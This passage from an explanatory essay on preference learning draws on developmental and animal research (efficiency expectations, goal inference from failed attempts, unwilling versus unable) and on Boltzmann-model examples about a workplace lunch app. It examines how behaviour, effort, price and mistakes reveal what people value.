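The Boltzmann model multiplies the probabilities of the separate choices, so their order doesn't affect the result. A learner has good reasons to take order into account. Jara-Ettinger, Lydic and colleagues, in *Beliefs about desires*, point out that people who have not tried the options choose only what they believe they will like, and may be disappointed. Four- and five-year-olds in their experiments expected people who knew the options to choose more consistently. If the employee's one sandwich came on the first day, it may have been a trial that went badly, and the 19 soups that followed are a better guide to the employee's preference. If it came on the last day, the employee may be getting tired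 of soup, so a learner should wait for the next few orders before treating the sandwich as noise.

### Acts that thwart each other

Consistency also matters between different acts. A person who wants something will not usually get in their own way. *Core Intuitions of Psychological Non-Contradiction* (Mascaro and Kovács, 2026) tests whether nine-month-olds assume this. Infants watched films of two gloved hands whose owner or owners were behind a screen. One hand collected three blocks and reached for a fourth, and the other grabbed the first hand by the wrist. In the comparison film, the experimenters had edited out the fourth block, so the hand was reaching for nothing in particular. The screen then rose to show either one person wearing both gloves or two people wearing one each.

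In the first study, infants who saw the comparison film looked longer at two people than at one (15.0 seconds against 11.2), presumably because there was more to look at. Infants who had seen the struggle over the block looked about equally long at both. The second study always revealed one person, and 32 infants looked at that person for 14.6 seconds after the struggle and 9.7 seconds after the comparison film. They seem to have expected two people after the struggle. But the difference appeared only in infants who saw the struggle first. Mascaro and Kovács suggest that the others had already learned from the comparison film that one person wore both gloves.

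In a third study, fifteen-month-olds looked for a toy in one of two boxes after seeing contradictory gestures. When one adult pointed to one box and then, with an "Oh!", to the other, the infants followed the second gesture. When two adults each pointed to a different box, the infants favoured neither box.

Both ideas apply to the lunch app. If the employee orders soup at 11:05, cancels it at 11:07 and orders a sandwich, the learner should count only the sandwich as a choice. If the account shows soup being ordered on one device while it is repeatedly cancelled on another, two people may be using the account.

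But people do act in conflicting ways. In Kleinberg and colleagues' smart pantry example, the owner wants Doritos but also limits the supply. A learner that never allowed contradictions would have to treat the owner as two people or discard half the evidence. It is safer for the learner to treat a conflict as something to explain, and to ask the person about it.

### What the lunch app should record

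When a menu has one item, the numerator and denominator of the Boltzmann formula are equal, so the probability of choosing that item is 1 however much or little the person likes it. Bayes' rule then leaves every candidate reward function as probable as before. A learner that applies the formula to the true set of options therefore automatically gives such a choice no weight. It can misread the choice if it assumes that a sandwich was also available when it was not.

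So the app should store, with each order, the alternatives the employee could have chosen. An alternative counts only if it was available, the employee noticed it, and they could afford it. Suppose that on six of the 19 soup days, the sandwich had sold out before the employee opened the app. On four more, it was on a second screen that the employee never opened. On another three, it cost more than the employee's lunch allowance, and the app takes no other payment. That leaves six soup orders and one sandwich order. With β = 1, the estimated gap falls from 2.9 to ln 6, or about 1.8. The usual 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 3.9, so the employee may have no preference.

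The other 13 orders still contain some information, because the employee, like Squirrel, could have taken nothing or gone out for lunch. If the app treats "no order" as an option, these orders show that the employee preferred soup to ordering nothing, but not whether they preferred soup to a sandwich.

Noticing is the hardest of the three to record. The app can log which dishes appeared, but a dish can appear without anyone reading its name. An employee may also skip the second screen because they are content with soup. If so, ignoring those four days discards a little evidence that they like soup. A cautious learner could give those days a small weight instead of none.

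The app also needs a record of which features the options share. Lucas and colleagues warn that an observer who misses the feature a person cares about may attribute the choice to another feature that goes with it. If soup is the only vegetarian dish, the employee's 19 choices of soup may express a preference for vegetarian food, in which case the employee would switch at once to a vegetarian curry if one were offered. The app can distinguish these possibilities only if the menu changes. Variety also helps with prediction. In a 2011 study that Hernik and Southgate cite, infants who saw someone keep reaching for one object while the alternatives changed expected that person to choose it over a completely new one. Choosing soup over sandwiches, pasta and salad gives much better evidence about soup than repeatedly choosing it over the same sandwich.

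### Why habits pass these tests

Habits are also selective and consistent. An employee who taps the soup button out of habit at every noon reminder, with an affordable sandwich in plain view beside it, meets all these conditions. So does someone who sees both dishes and leaves a preset soup order unchanged.

Very regular choices may even suggest habit. With β = 1 and a true gap of 1, someone who chose afresh each day would take soup on about 15 days out of 20, and would take it on 19 or more in only about one month in 60. Habit could easily produce 19 soups, but so could a strong preference, since a gap of 3 gives an expected count of about 19. Another month of the same menu would not help the learner tell habit from strong preference, because either would lead the employee to order soup again.

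## Efficient action and the price a person will pay

What the employee buys in a month when soup costs more than a sandwich might show how much they want soup. If the office canteen stops serving soup and the employee starts climbing four flights of stairs to a kitchen that still has it, soup is probably worth the climb to them. This reasoning assumes that people don't take more trouble than their goals require. Since the 1990s, developmental psychologists have been testing whether infants make the same assumption.

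### The barrier experiment

*Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues, 1995) reports the first of these tests, in which one-year-olds watched a cartoon. *Teleological Stance* (Wik, 2021) describes the procedure. A small ball approached a barrier with a large ball on the other side, went back, then jumped over the barrier and touched the large ball. Once the infants had habituated, the experimenters removed the barrier. The infants then looked longer when the small ball repeated its jump than when it rolled straight to the large one.

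A control group saw the same jump, but with the barrier behind the small ball, where it blocked nothing. These infants looked about equally long at the two test events. If infants found jumps more interesting than straight paths, the control group should have looked longer at the jump too.

György Gergely and Gergely Csibra called this way of understanding behaviour the teleological stance, in which the observer explains an action by the goal it serves. The observer expects the agent to reach the goal as efficiently as the surroundings allow. Someone who knows any two of the action, the goal and the constraints of the surroundings can therefore infer the third.

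In the barrier experiment, infants knew the goal and the new constraint (no barrier) and expected a new action. Csibra and colleagues tested the other two inferences in 2003, as Wik recounts, and found evidence of both in twelve-month-olds and of neither in nine-month-olds. In one experiment, a screen hid whatever the agent was jumping over. Twelve-month-olds looked longer when the screen came away and there was nothing behind it, so they had apparently inferred an obstacle from the jump. In the other, they saw the action and the constraint but not where the agent ended up, and they seemed to infer a goal.

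Inferring hidden constraints is useful to a value learner. Suppose an employee walks round the courtyard every day, although the learner's map shows a path across it. The employee may be avoiding something the map leaves out, such as ice or a talkative colleague. A learner that assumed its map was complete would have to conclude that the employee likes long walks or plans badly.

Researchers dispute whether infants think about the agent's mind at all. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) opens with two explanations of why the chicken crossed the road, one citing an outcome ("To get to the other side") and the other a mental state ("It wanted to be on the other side"). Gergely and colleagues at first favoured the mental-state explanation for their results. Premack and Premack (1997), in *Motor competence as integral to attribution of goal*, replied that the data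 did not support it, and Gergely and Csibra later accepted that an outcome explanation would do equally well. Csibra, in *Action understanding in infancy*, argues that infants can attribute goals to actions without understanding desires.

A value learner needs more than the first kind of answer. It can predict from "to get soup" that the employee will use the stairs when the lift breaks down, but not how many flights they would climb.

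### Effort as a matter of degree

Liu (2020), in *Nature and origins of intuitive psychology in human infants*, summarises three experiments, each with 20 six-month-olds, that tested whether infants have a notion of more or less effort or know only that agents go round obstacles. In the first, infants watched an agent leap over tall barriers. When a low barrier then appeared, they looked longer if the agent made another high leap than if it jumped just high enough.

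Another group first saw the agent make the same high leaps with no barrier in its way. When a low barrier then blocked its path, these infants also looked longer at the needlessly high leap. They still expected the agent to save effort, even though they had seen it waste effort before. Infants who never saw a barrier in the agent's way did not look longer at the high leap, so the other infants were not simply drawn to big jumps.

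### How strong the infant evidence is

Wik's student thesis in psychology is a meta-analysis of this effect, pooling 15 papers and 1,020 infants between three and 15 months old. In the 36 conditions where infants had first seen an efficient agent, they looked longer at the inefficient action, with a standardised effect of 0.43. In the 17 control conditions the effect was close to zero (−0.07), which makes it less likely that the original control group showed no preference merely because it had too few infants.

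The figure of 0.43 is probably too high. The experimental groups averaged about 20 infants, and small studies tended to report the largest effects, as one would expect if weak results stayed unpublished. Kunin and colleagues' larger analysis, which includes many of the same experiments along with others about physical objects, gives a rough idea of how much too high. When they corrected for missing studies, their overall effect fell from 0.29 to 0.17 or 0.23, depending on the method. If Wik's estimate shrank in proportion, it would be between 0.25 and 0.34, and a study with 20 infants would miss an effect of that size more than half the time.

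The two analyses also disagree about age. Wik found the largest effect, 0.83, at 12 to 14 months and no reliable effect at three and a half months, whereas Kunin and colleagues found smaller effects in older infants. Their sample stopped at 12 months and covered several kinds of expectation, which may explain part of the difference. A more recent study supports Wik's finding for one-year-olds. In *Young Children’s Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent’s Utility*, Schlingloff-Nemecz, Pomiechowska and colleagues (2025) found that 24 twelve-month-olds looked at a needless detour for 17.3 seconds and at the direct route for 10.0. Those data are about 324 times as probable if infants expect efficiency as they are if infants don't.

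Infants too young to reach for things are the hardest to assess. Liu and Almeida (2022), in *Knowing before doing*, reanalysed the looking times of 650 such infants. The infants showed the most understanding of an action when it had a visible effect at the moment of contact and when there was clear evidence of the person's goal. However, the paper's condition tables list only 264 infants who took the efficiency test, all from two papers co-authored by Elizabeth Spelke.

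In one of those papers, Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019) had three-month-olds watch a hand reach over a barrier. Once the barrier was gone, the infants looked longer at a needlessly curved reach than at a direct one if the hand touched an object and the object lit up. They did not look longer if the hand stopped short and the object lit up half a second later. An action is efficient only relative to what it achieves, so an observer who can't tell what it achieves can't judge whether it is efficient.

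### From cost to value

Economists usually describe a choice as a trade between what a person gets and what they give up:

U = R − C

Here R is the reward, C is the cost of the action, and U is the utility, which is the reward minus the cost. Suppose a person climbs stairs at a cost of 3 to get soup but turns back when the climb would cost 5. If staying put is worth zero and the person always takes the better option, the soup is worth more than 3 and less than 5.

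Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, tested whether infants reason like this. In their first experiment, an agent jumped a low barrier to reach one target but refused to jump a medium one. To reach a second target, it jumped the medium barrier but refused a tall one. If jumping the three barriers takes 1, 3 and 5 units of effort, the first target is worth between 1 and 3 units to the agent and the second between 3 and 5. The experimenters then removed the barriers and put the agent between the two targets. Infants looked for 28.4 seconds when it chose the first target and 21.8 seconds when it chose the second, so they seem to have expected it to prefer the one it had worked harder for.

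The agent had approached each target equally often and refused each equally often, and its jumps all took the same time, so infants could not have relied on frequency or duration. Two further experiments replaced the barriers with ramps and then with gaps in the ground, with the same result. Across all 80 infants, looking times averaged 27.0 seconds for the less valued target and 21.6 for the more valued one. These results show that infants rank the two targets, but not that they assign them numbers.

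The experiment also qualifies Luo and Baillargeon's caution about scenes with only one object. During the first part, the agent never had both targets in front of it, so it never chose between them. Infants could still rank the targets by comparing how much effort the agent would make to reach each one. Likewise, a learner that has never seen soup and sandwiches on the same menu can still compare them if it knows that the employee walked ten minutes for soup on Monday and wouldn't walk five for a sandwich on Tuesday.

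People also give up or risk things other than effort to get what they want. In *Dangerous Ground*, Liu, Pepe and colleagues (2022) showed infants a ball that fell into a trench and shattered, then an agent making identical jumps over trenches of different depths to reach its targets. Thirteen-month-olds expected the agent to prefer the target for which it had risked the deeper fall. Ten-month-olds did not respond consistently. An adult ordering lunch might have to spend money, wait, or endure the embarrassment of holding up a queue, and a learner that counts only the money will misjudge how much that person values the meal.

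A value learner will also go wrong if it assumes that the same act is equally hard for everyone. Four flights of stairs are harder for someone with a bad knee. If that person climbs them for soup, they must want it more than a fit colleague who does the same, or at least more than the climb alone would suggest.

### What a price rise adds to the lunch record

The employee's 19 soups and one sandwich gave the learner β times the utility gap, but neither number separately. A change in price can separate them. Let *g* be the gap in euros and *p* a surcharge on soup. Under the Boltzmann model, the odds of choosing soup are then

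P(soup) / P(sandwich) = exp(β[g − p])

With no surcharge the odds were 19 to 1, so βg is ln 19, or 2.94. Suppose the kitchen adds two euros to the price of soup, and the employee orders it on 15 of the next 20 days. The odds are now 3 to 1, so β(g − 2) is ln 3, or 1.10. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 2β = 1.85, so β is about 0.92 per euro and *g* is about 3.2 euros. In practice the learner would need more than 40 orders, because a fall from 19 to 15 could easily be chance.

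If the employee still orders soup 19 times out of 20 after the surcharge, the subtraction gives β = 0 and *g* has no finite value. Perhaps the employee likes soup so much that two euros make hardly any difference, or they never look at the price. A larger surcharge would help distinguish these explanations, as long as the app makes it hard to miss.

When a person pays extra for an option, that choice can give the learner as much evidence as several choices made at equal prices. Suppose β = 1 and the learner is unsure whether an employee values soup three euros above a sandwich or is indifferent. At equal prices, the employee would choose soup with probability 0.95 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so an order for soup favours the first by a factor of 1.9. If soup carries a two-euro surcharge, the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.12, and the factor is 6.1. The learner would need almost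 three soup orders at equal prices to get as much evidence.

Refusing to pay is often much less informative. If soup costs five euros more and the employee takes the sandwich, the learner should shift towards indifference by a factor of only 1.1. Most people who think soup is worth three euros more would also refuse, so the refusal mainly rules out a very strong preference for soup.

### Working backwards from a whole route

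Getting lunch usually takes several steps, each requiring some effort. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) extend the reasoning to entire routes. Their agent moves through a maze of squares to reach a goal, using 1 unit of effort for each straight step and √2 for each diagonal one. For each possible goal, a computer calculates the route from every square that takes the least effort. They assume that the agent usually but not always steps along that route, and use Bayes' rule to turn the steps observed so far into a probability for each goal. They call this inverse planning.

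They compared the model's answers with those of 16 people, who watched unfinished routes and rated how likely the agent was to be heading for each of three marked goals. In some mazes the agent walked round a solid wall, on a path that suited goals A and B about equally well, and people rated the two as similarly likely. In others the wall had a gap offering a short cut to B. When the agent went round anyway, people took this as evidence against B and rated it less likely.

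Baker and colleagues consider three explanations for detours. If a woman walking down the street suddenly stops and runs back the way she came, she may be moving erratically, she may have changed her mind about where to go, or she may have just posted a letter and be hurrying to her next errand. The researchers built a version of the model for each explanation. In the first experiment, the version in which goals can change matched people's ratings best.

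A value learner needs the second and third explanations as well as the first. If it can explain a detour only as noise, it has to lower β, which makes everything else the person does weaker evidence of what they want. For example, it would infer that an employee who goes to the soup kitchen by way of the post office cares little about lunch.

The maze model also assumes that the agent can see the whole maze. People often can't, so someone who walks past a shortcut may not know about it. A detour is evidence against a goal only if the person knew of a better route.

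### When the effort is the point

Some deliberate behaviour is an inefficient way to reach any goal beyond the behaviour itself. For example, a dancer who slides right, slides left and jumps ends up where they started. Schachner and Carey (2013), in *Reasoning about ‘irrational’ actions*, propose that people who see such behaviour infer that the movements themselves are the goal.

In their first experiment, adults watched an animated character called Tim jump and move left, then jump and move right, and so on. Some saw Tim in an empty space. Others saw balls and coloured boxes around him, so that the same movements sorted the balls by colour. The experimenters asked what Tim intended, then showed one more move that either continued the left-right pattern or broke it. Someone who thinks Tim is dancing should expect the pattern to continue, while someone who thinks he is sorting should expect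 the next yellow ball to go into the yellow box, whichever side that is on. Across three experiments, adults concluded that the movement was the goal only if it looked intentional and was not an efficient way to achieve anything else.

Schachner and Carey explain why observers should conclude that the movement itself is the goal only as a last resort. Any movement fits some goal of the form "to move exactly like that", so such goals, as a class, don't predict any particular movement. They compare this to guessing whether a computer is printing even numbers or powers of two. If it prints 16 and 64, both rules fit, but powers of two is the better guess because that rule allows far fewer numbers. Similarly, "sorting the balls" is a better explanation than "moving in this pattern" when both fit.

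It is hard to infer how much a person values something from the effort they make to get it, because they may enjoy the effort itself. An employee who walks a kilometre for soup when the shop next door also sells soup may love that particular soup, or may want a walk. If the employee wants the walk, a learner that treats the distance only as effort spent on getting the soup will greatly overestimate the soup's value. The learner could test this by offering free delivery from the same kitchen. If the employee declines and walks anyway, the soup was probably not the main attraction.

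Play often involves unnecessary effort. A golfer, for example, could carry the ball to the hole instead of hitting it. Yet Baker and colleagues use golf as an example of rational planning, in which each stroke counts as 1 and the player tries to finish with the lowest total. Golfers are efficient given the rules, and the rules make the game worth playing. A household robot that carried the ball to the hole would have correctly inferred the goal of each stroke but not why people play.

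People also act inefficiently when they follow rituals and conventions. Children who watch someone open a puzzle box often over-imitate, copying steps that plainly do nothing, such as tapping the box. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* (Rizvanović, Király and Sebanz, 2025) describes an earlier study in which four- and five-year-olds had seen both an efficient and an inefficient way to open a box. They used the inefficient way more when the person who had demonstrated it was in the room, and the efficient way more when they were alone. Children also copy useless steps more when an adult presents them as the way things are done. They may want to be like the adult, or think the steps are required. Neither reason implies that they enjoy tapping the box, so a learner should not conclude that they value tapping for its own sake.

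### Costs that people bear together

Coordination can make an efficient person look wasteful. According to Rizvanović and colleagues, infants expect a lone agent to be efficient but suspend that expectation when two agents work towards a shared goal. Adults working together sometimes exaggerate a movement so that a partner can predict it, and they choose routes that reduce the pair's total effort rather than their own. In the researchers' own experiment, 101 children aged three to six copied a useless step in opening a box about as often after watching two people open it together as after watching one person do it.

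Suppose the employee waits 20 minutes for soup every Friday because the whole team orders from one slow kitchen. The wait would suggest that the soup is worth 20 minutes to the employee if they were ordering alone, but they may have little interest in the soup and wait so they can eat with colleagues. Similarly, someone who carries soup up four flights of stairs for an injured colleague shows something about how much they care for the colleague.

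An observer has to know who an effort is meant to benefit, and infants seem to find this difficult. Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues found that twelve-month-olds expected an agent to save its own effort. In two further experiments, with 24 infants each, they found no good evidence that infants expected a helper to save someone else's effort. Three-year-olds did better. When asked which of two characters had helped, they picked the one who had shortened the other's route.

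### Why efficiency does not exclude habit

Inefficiency is a poor reason for a value learner to discard behaviour as evidence. An employee who takes a roundabout route to the kitchen may be avoiding ice, running an errand, enjoying the walk or keeping a friend company, and in most of these cases they still want lunch.

Efficiency is no better at identifying behaviour that should be discarded. Practice removes unnecessary steps, so a habitual act is often the one that takes the least effort. An employee who taps the soup button without thinking spends about a second and makes no detour. Because the tap takes so little effort, it also shows little about what the employee values. If choosing the sandwich would take three seconds longer, tapping soup shows at most that the sandwich isn't worth those three seconds to the employee, who could still slightly prefer it.

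Acts that take effort can become habits too. Suppose the canteen brings soup back after two months, but the employee keeps climbing to the fourth floor, much as the ball in the barrier experiment kept jumping after the barrier was gone. The employee may not know the soup is back, may prefer the soup upstairs, or may be used to the stairs. A learner could tell them that the canteen has soup again and see whether they go there instead. If they do, they still want soup and had only been following an outdated route.

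Until it has an answer, the learner should rely most on the first few climbs, when the employee had no routine for the stairs and had to decide whether soup was worth the climb. Forty later climbs may add very little evidence.

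## Trying again after failure: telling attempts from errors

Suppose someone locks the stairwell and the employee takes the service lift to the fourth-floor kitchen instead. The employee was evidently climbing the stairs to get soup, not following a routine that happened to end at the kitchen. Reaching the same end by different routes when circumstances change is called equifinality. It helps an observer tell a goal from a fixed movement, because a fixed movement fails when something blocks it.

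Infants may need to see very little variation to attribute a goal. They attributed one to Csibra's box once it went round an obstacle sometimes on one side and sometimes on the other, though its path varied only slightly and only among efficient routes. In *Goal attribution to inanimate agents by 6.5-month-old infants* (2008), Csibra concludes that variability is the most important behavioural cue for identifying a goal-directed agent. One extra detour is weak evidence for such a strong claim. As Wik points out, infants also attributed a goal to the humanoid robot in the earlier experiment, which never varied its path. They may need variation only from things that don't look like people.

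The box also had no particular reason to change sides, and a program that picked a button at random would show the same kind of variety. A value learner should look for variation that responds to an obstacle. If the app rejects the employee's card, and the employee phones the kitchen and then walks over with cash, they want that soup. Someone tapping out of habit might well have taken whatever the office vending machine had.

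### Recovering the goal from a miss

When an action succeeds, the person has done what they were trying to do, so an observer could respond correctly by attending only to the result. In *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?*, Call and Tomasello (2008) therefore regard failed attempts and accidents as the best test of whether an observer understands goals.

Andrew Meltzoff ran such a test with 18-month-olds in 1995. An adult tried to pull apart a dumbbell-shaped toy, but a hand slipped off one end. When given the toy, infants who had seen only this failure pulled it apart as often as infants who had watched the adult succeed. To check whether the toy's shape alone prompted the pulling, Meltzoff had mechanical pincers grip the toy, pull and slip in the same way. Infants who watched the pincers were much less likely to pull the toy apart.

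Younger infants can infer a goal from a failed attempt if the surroundings provide enough clues. Brandone and Wellman (2009), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, habituated infants to a person reaching over a barrier for a ball, then took the barrier away. Infants of 10 and 12 months looked longer when the person kept reaching in an arc, even if the earlier reaches had fallen short of the ball. Eight-month-olds did so only if the person had grasped the ball. The older infants could apparently work out the goal from the shape of the reach and the position of the barrier.

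Accidents pose a different problem because they produce a result the person didn't intend. In a 1998 study by Malinda Carpenter and colleagues, infants aged 14 to 18 months copied an adult's intentional actions more than accidental ones. *The Early Social Cognition Inventory (ESCI)* describes a later version of the task. The experimenter flaps the lid of a box and says "Whoops!", then presses a button and says "There!", and the box opens to show a fish. A child passes by pressing the button without flapping the lid. But the button press always comes last in this version, so a child could pass by copying the adult's final action.

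### Unwilling or unable

An observer may also need to know why nothing happened. In *Unwilling versus unable*, by Behne, Carpenter and colleagues, a woman handed toys to infants but sometimes failed to deliver one, either because she was unwilling (for example, she teased the infant with the toy or played with it herself) or because she was unable (for example, she dropped it). Infants of 9, 12 and 18 months were more impatient when she was unwilling, reaching for the toy or looking away. Six-month-olds showed no such difference.

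Call, Hare and colleagues (2004), in *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'*, tried a similar procedure with chimpanzees. A person passed food through a clear panel and occasionally withheld a piece. Tomasello, one of the researchers, explains in *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* (2022) how they tried to stop the chimpanzees from relying on the movements alone. They matched each of three unwilling acts (staring at the food, eating it and teasing) with two unable acts that looked similar. For teasing, these were dropping the food on the way and trying to force it through a hole that was too small.

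In *Unwilling or unable?* (Völter, Lonardo and colleagues, 2023), the 12 chimpanzees left earlier overall when the person was unwilling rather than unable. They left sooner after teasing than after clumsiness, but not reliably sooner than when the hole was blocked. They also begged and protested more when teased than when the hole was blocked, but not reliably more than when the person was clumsy.

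Other species don't always show the difference in the same way. In *Correction*, Canteloup and Meunier (2019) reanalysed their data on 15 Tonkean macaques after learning of statistical errors. The monkeys grabbed at the food more when the person was unwilling, but begged more when the person was unable or distracted. Researchers who count any difference in behaviour as a success have several chances to find one.

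Schünemann, Keller and colleagues (2021), in *Dogs distinguish human intentional and unintentional action*, tested 51 pet dogs. An experimenter fed each dog through a gap in a transparent partition, then did not deliver the food in one of three ways. She pulled it back with a "ha-ha!", dropped it with an "oops!", or said "oh!" when she found the gap closed. Each time, the food ended up on her side, where the dog could walk round to get it. If dogs understand when she means to keep the food, they should wait longer before fetching it in that case. On average, a dog spent 43% of its total waiting time in the teasing condition, 32% in the clumsy one and 25% in the blocked one.

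But the dogs may have been responding to her voice. Schünemann and colleagues acknowledge that the teasing tone may have sounded like a command, and that pet dogs have had years to learn what happens when someone snatches food away. Völter and colleagues removed the words and the access to the food, and ran two experiments with 48 dogs each. Dogs still spent more time away from the experimenter when she teased them than when she fumbled. The first experiment also included a blocked hole, and dogs spent even more time away in that condition, although the experimenter was just as willing to feed them.

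In the second experiment, one woman teased the dogs and another fumbled. Afterwards, 47% of the dogs that approached either woman went to the clumsy one first, and when both women pointed at bowls, the dogs chose the clumsy woman's bowl 46% of the time. Neither figure differs reliably from chance. In a comparable test in the 1990s, chimpanzees showed no preference for someone who spilled their juice by accident over someone who poured it on the floor on purpose. The dogs reacted to the act in front of them, but the experiment gave no evidence that they carried a judgement about the person into a new situation. Völter and colleagues say only that dogs behaved as if they understood intentions.

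Sceptics suggest that animals follow learned rules about behaviour, such as "food that drops may still come my way". Call and Tomasello reply that a rule can explain any one result, but each of the many experiments with chimpanzees needs a different rule. Some later experiments also kept the person's behaviour identical. In one that Tomasello describes, apes watched someone twirl a piece of metal on top of a box containing food. They tended to wait longer if they had previously seen the person work latches and open boxes than if the person had only fiddled with latches and taken food from a pocket. The twirling looked like an attempt to open the box only in the first case.

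A value learner could rely on rules as long as its users kept behaving as they did when it learned those rules. The rule "Treat every quick cancellation as a slip" might work for years, then fail when the office starts a game in which people order and cancel to win a voucher. A learner that infers what the person was trying to do is more likely to detect that circumstances have changed. It can also use the distinction between unwilling and unable. For example, an employee who orders no soup because the payment page crashed hasn't turned soup down.

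### Signals of a mistake

Software rarely sees a hand slip, but it can often see what the person does next.

| Signal | Example in the lunch app | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Undoing | Cancelling soup four seconds after ordering it | A colleague has just suggested going out |
| Retrying | Sending the order again after the payment fails | An impatient double tap |
| Surprise | Opening the order page as soon as the soup arrives | The kitchen sent the wrong dish |
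| Apology | Writing "sorry, wrong button" to the kitchen | A polite excuse for a change of mind |
| Corrected course | Opening the soup page, going straight back and choosing a sandwich | Comparing the two |

Someone who undoes an order didn't want what they were about to get, whereas someone who retries an order wanted it and hasn't got it yet. A learner that counts only completed orders will miss the failed attempt, and one that counts every tap will treat one wish for soup as two.

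Suppose the employee orders soup, cancels it four seconds later and orders a sandwich. The soup could have been a slip, or the employee could have had a change of mind. Assume that 4% of orders are slips, roughly the share of accidental clicks that Kaplan and colleagues found in advertising, and that people cancel 60% of their slips within ten seconds but only 0.5% of the orders they meant to place. Out of 10,000 orders, 400 are slips and 9,600 are deliberate. People quickly cancel 240 of the slips and 48 of the deliberate orders, so five out of six quick cancellations follow a slip.

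The timing of a cancellation matters. If people cancel 2% of slips and 3% of deliberate orders about an hour later, those cancellations include eight slips and 288 changes of mind. Apart from the 4%, these rates are invented, but the company could estimate them by asking a sample of people why they cancelled.

Either way, the employee wanted the sandwich in the end. But if tapping soup was a slip, it is no evidence that they like soup. If they changed their mind, they did want soup at 11:58, and something then made the sandwich more attractive. A cancelled slice of cake is harder to interpret, because people disagree about whether giving in to temptation is a mistake.

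### Why errors are worth keeping

If the learner deletes every order it identifies as a slip, it also loses the correction, which is often the most informative part of the behaviour. Suppose the learner has been recording only the first order of each day, and on two of the 19 soup days the employee cancelled within seconds and ordered a sandwich. Deleting those two days leaves 17 soups and one sandwich. With β = 1, the estimated gap is then ln 17, or about 2.8, hardly less than the original 2.9. If the learner instead counts those two days as sandwich days, the record is 17 to three and the gap falls to about 1.7.

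A correction may even deserve more weight than an ordinary order, because the employee had to notice which dish they had ordered and make the effort to change it. Someone who taps soup at the noon reminder may be giving the choice little attention or effort.

Orders that people don't quickly cancel also become slightly more trustworthy. In the example with 10,000 orders, 160 of these 9,712 uncancelled orders are slips, so the chance that any one of them is a slip drops from 4% to about 1.6%. This works only if the app clearly shows people what they have just ordered.

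### Mistaken goals, plans and actions

Not every mistake is a slip of the thumb. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, built a model of an observer who expects mistakes at three levels:

- **Goals.** At each step, the agent has a small chance of confusing its goal with a similar one. Someone spelling "pear" with lettered blocks may aim for "paer" for a while before returning to the right word.
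- **Plans.** The agent thinks only a limited number of steps ahead, acts, and then plans again. It can therefore use up something it will need later.
- **Actions.** The agent usually does what it planned, but occasionally does something else, such as dropping a block in the wrong place.

The planning part works as follows. The agent searches through possible future situations and estimates the total cost of reaching its goal by way of each one:

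f = c + h

Here *c* is the cost of getting to that situation and *h* is a rough estimate of the remaining cost. The agent examines a situation with probability proportional to exp(−f/γ), so it mostly considers promising ones, and a larger γ makes the search more random. This resembles the Boltzmann formula, but both what the agent considers and what it does are random. The estimate *h* can also be systematically wrong. In one of the puzzles it leaves out locked doors, so the agent may set off towards a gem without the keys it needs.

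To infer an agent's goal, a computer simulates hundreds of hypothetical agents with different goals and plans. As the real agent moves, the computer gives more weight to the simulated agents whose behaviour matches. A simulated agent that has blundered into a dead end can still count strongly in favour of the goal it was heading for.

Alanqary and colleagues compared the model's answers with people's in two experiments. In the first, 18 people watched an agent in a maze try to collect one of three gems, some of them behind locked doors. Each key worked only once. In one film, the agent used a key on the first door on the way to the red gem, left the two other keys behind, and got stuck at the second door. People recognised that it wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door, although they could see that it would never get there. The new model made the same inference. A Boltzmann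 model's estimate shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach without a key.

In the second experiment, 27 people guessed which of five words an agent was spelling with blocks. When the agent stacked "paer", people and the new model favoured "pear". The Boltzmann model put more weight on words like "reap", which took fewer moves to reach. Across all the films, the new model's answers correlated with people's at 0.87 in the maze and 0.86 with the blocks, where 1 is perfect agreement. It did better overall than the Boltzmann model and than versions that each left out one kind of mistake.

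The full model did not always do best. In the maze, models that allowed only for mistaken actions did slightly better on films that contained only mistaken actions. With the blocks, the Boltzmann model handled short-sighted plans well, probably because the agent needed to undo only one or two moves. The researchers had designed the films to contain the kinds of mistakes their model allowed for, and they fitted and judged each model on the same answers, though the full model kept its lead in most of the settings they tried. The observer also knew all the possible goals in advance and shared the agent's knowledge of the puzzle, whereas a learner that watches real people has to work out what they believe as well as what they want.

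People were better at inferring goals than at explaining mistakes. When the researchers asked whether a mistake had occurred, participants noticed 81% of the mistakes in the maze and 70% of those with the blocks, but they correctly identified mistaken actions only 20% of the time. A company that paid onlookers to label users' mistakes might therefore get poor labels even from people who understood what the users wanted.

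In the lunch app, the learner should correct errors differently at each of the three levels. An employee who orders miso when they meant minestrone has confused two names, so the learner should look for dishes whose names sound like the one ordered. If their thumb landed on the wrong button, the dish they wanted is probably next to the one they ordered on the screen. An employee who spends the week's lunch allowance on expensive soup by Thursday, and can afford only a sandwich on Friday, has planned badly. The Friday sandwich is no evidence that they have stopped liking soup, and the earlier overspending suggests that they like it.

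### When no correction follows

This depends on the person noticing the mistake and caring enough to fix it. An employee who forgets to tick "no onions" may eat the soup without realising. Another may order soup instead of a sandwich and notice at once, but find that cancelling costs a euro. If the sandwich is worth only 50 cents more to them, they will keep the soup. The learner can conclude that fixing the mistake wasn't worth a euro to them, but not that they meant to order soup.

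Fatigue produces mistakes that people are especially unlikely to catch. A radiologist at the end of a long shift might miss a small shadow on a lung scan. They wouldn't go back, apologise or look surprised, because they wouldn't know they had missed anything. A learner that treated each reading as a considered choice would infer that the radiologist cares less about small shadows late in a shift.

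The learner can look for a pattern across the shift instead. If the radiologist finds 90% of such shadows in the morning, 80% in the last hour, and 90% again the next day, fatigue is a better explanation than a change of values every evening. But the radiologist may also be hurrying to clear urgent cases and knowingly accepting more misses. Showing the same scan again after a night's rest would help. If the radiologist marks the shadow straight away and says they would have wanted to report it the day before, the learner has the correction that was missing.

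Tics are a problem because they recur without being attempts at anything. A tic is a sudden, repeated movement or sound that a person may be able to hold back for a while. If a hand tic makes an employee tap "extra bread" several times a week, the learner may infer that the employee consistently likes bread. But the taps would probably depend little on what is on the menu, and might also occur on screens where they do nothing.

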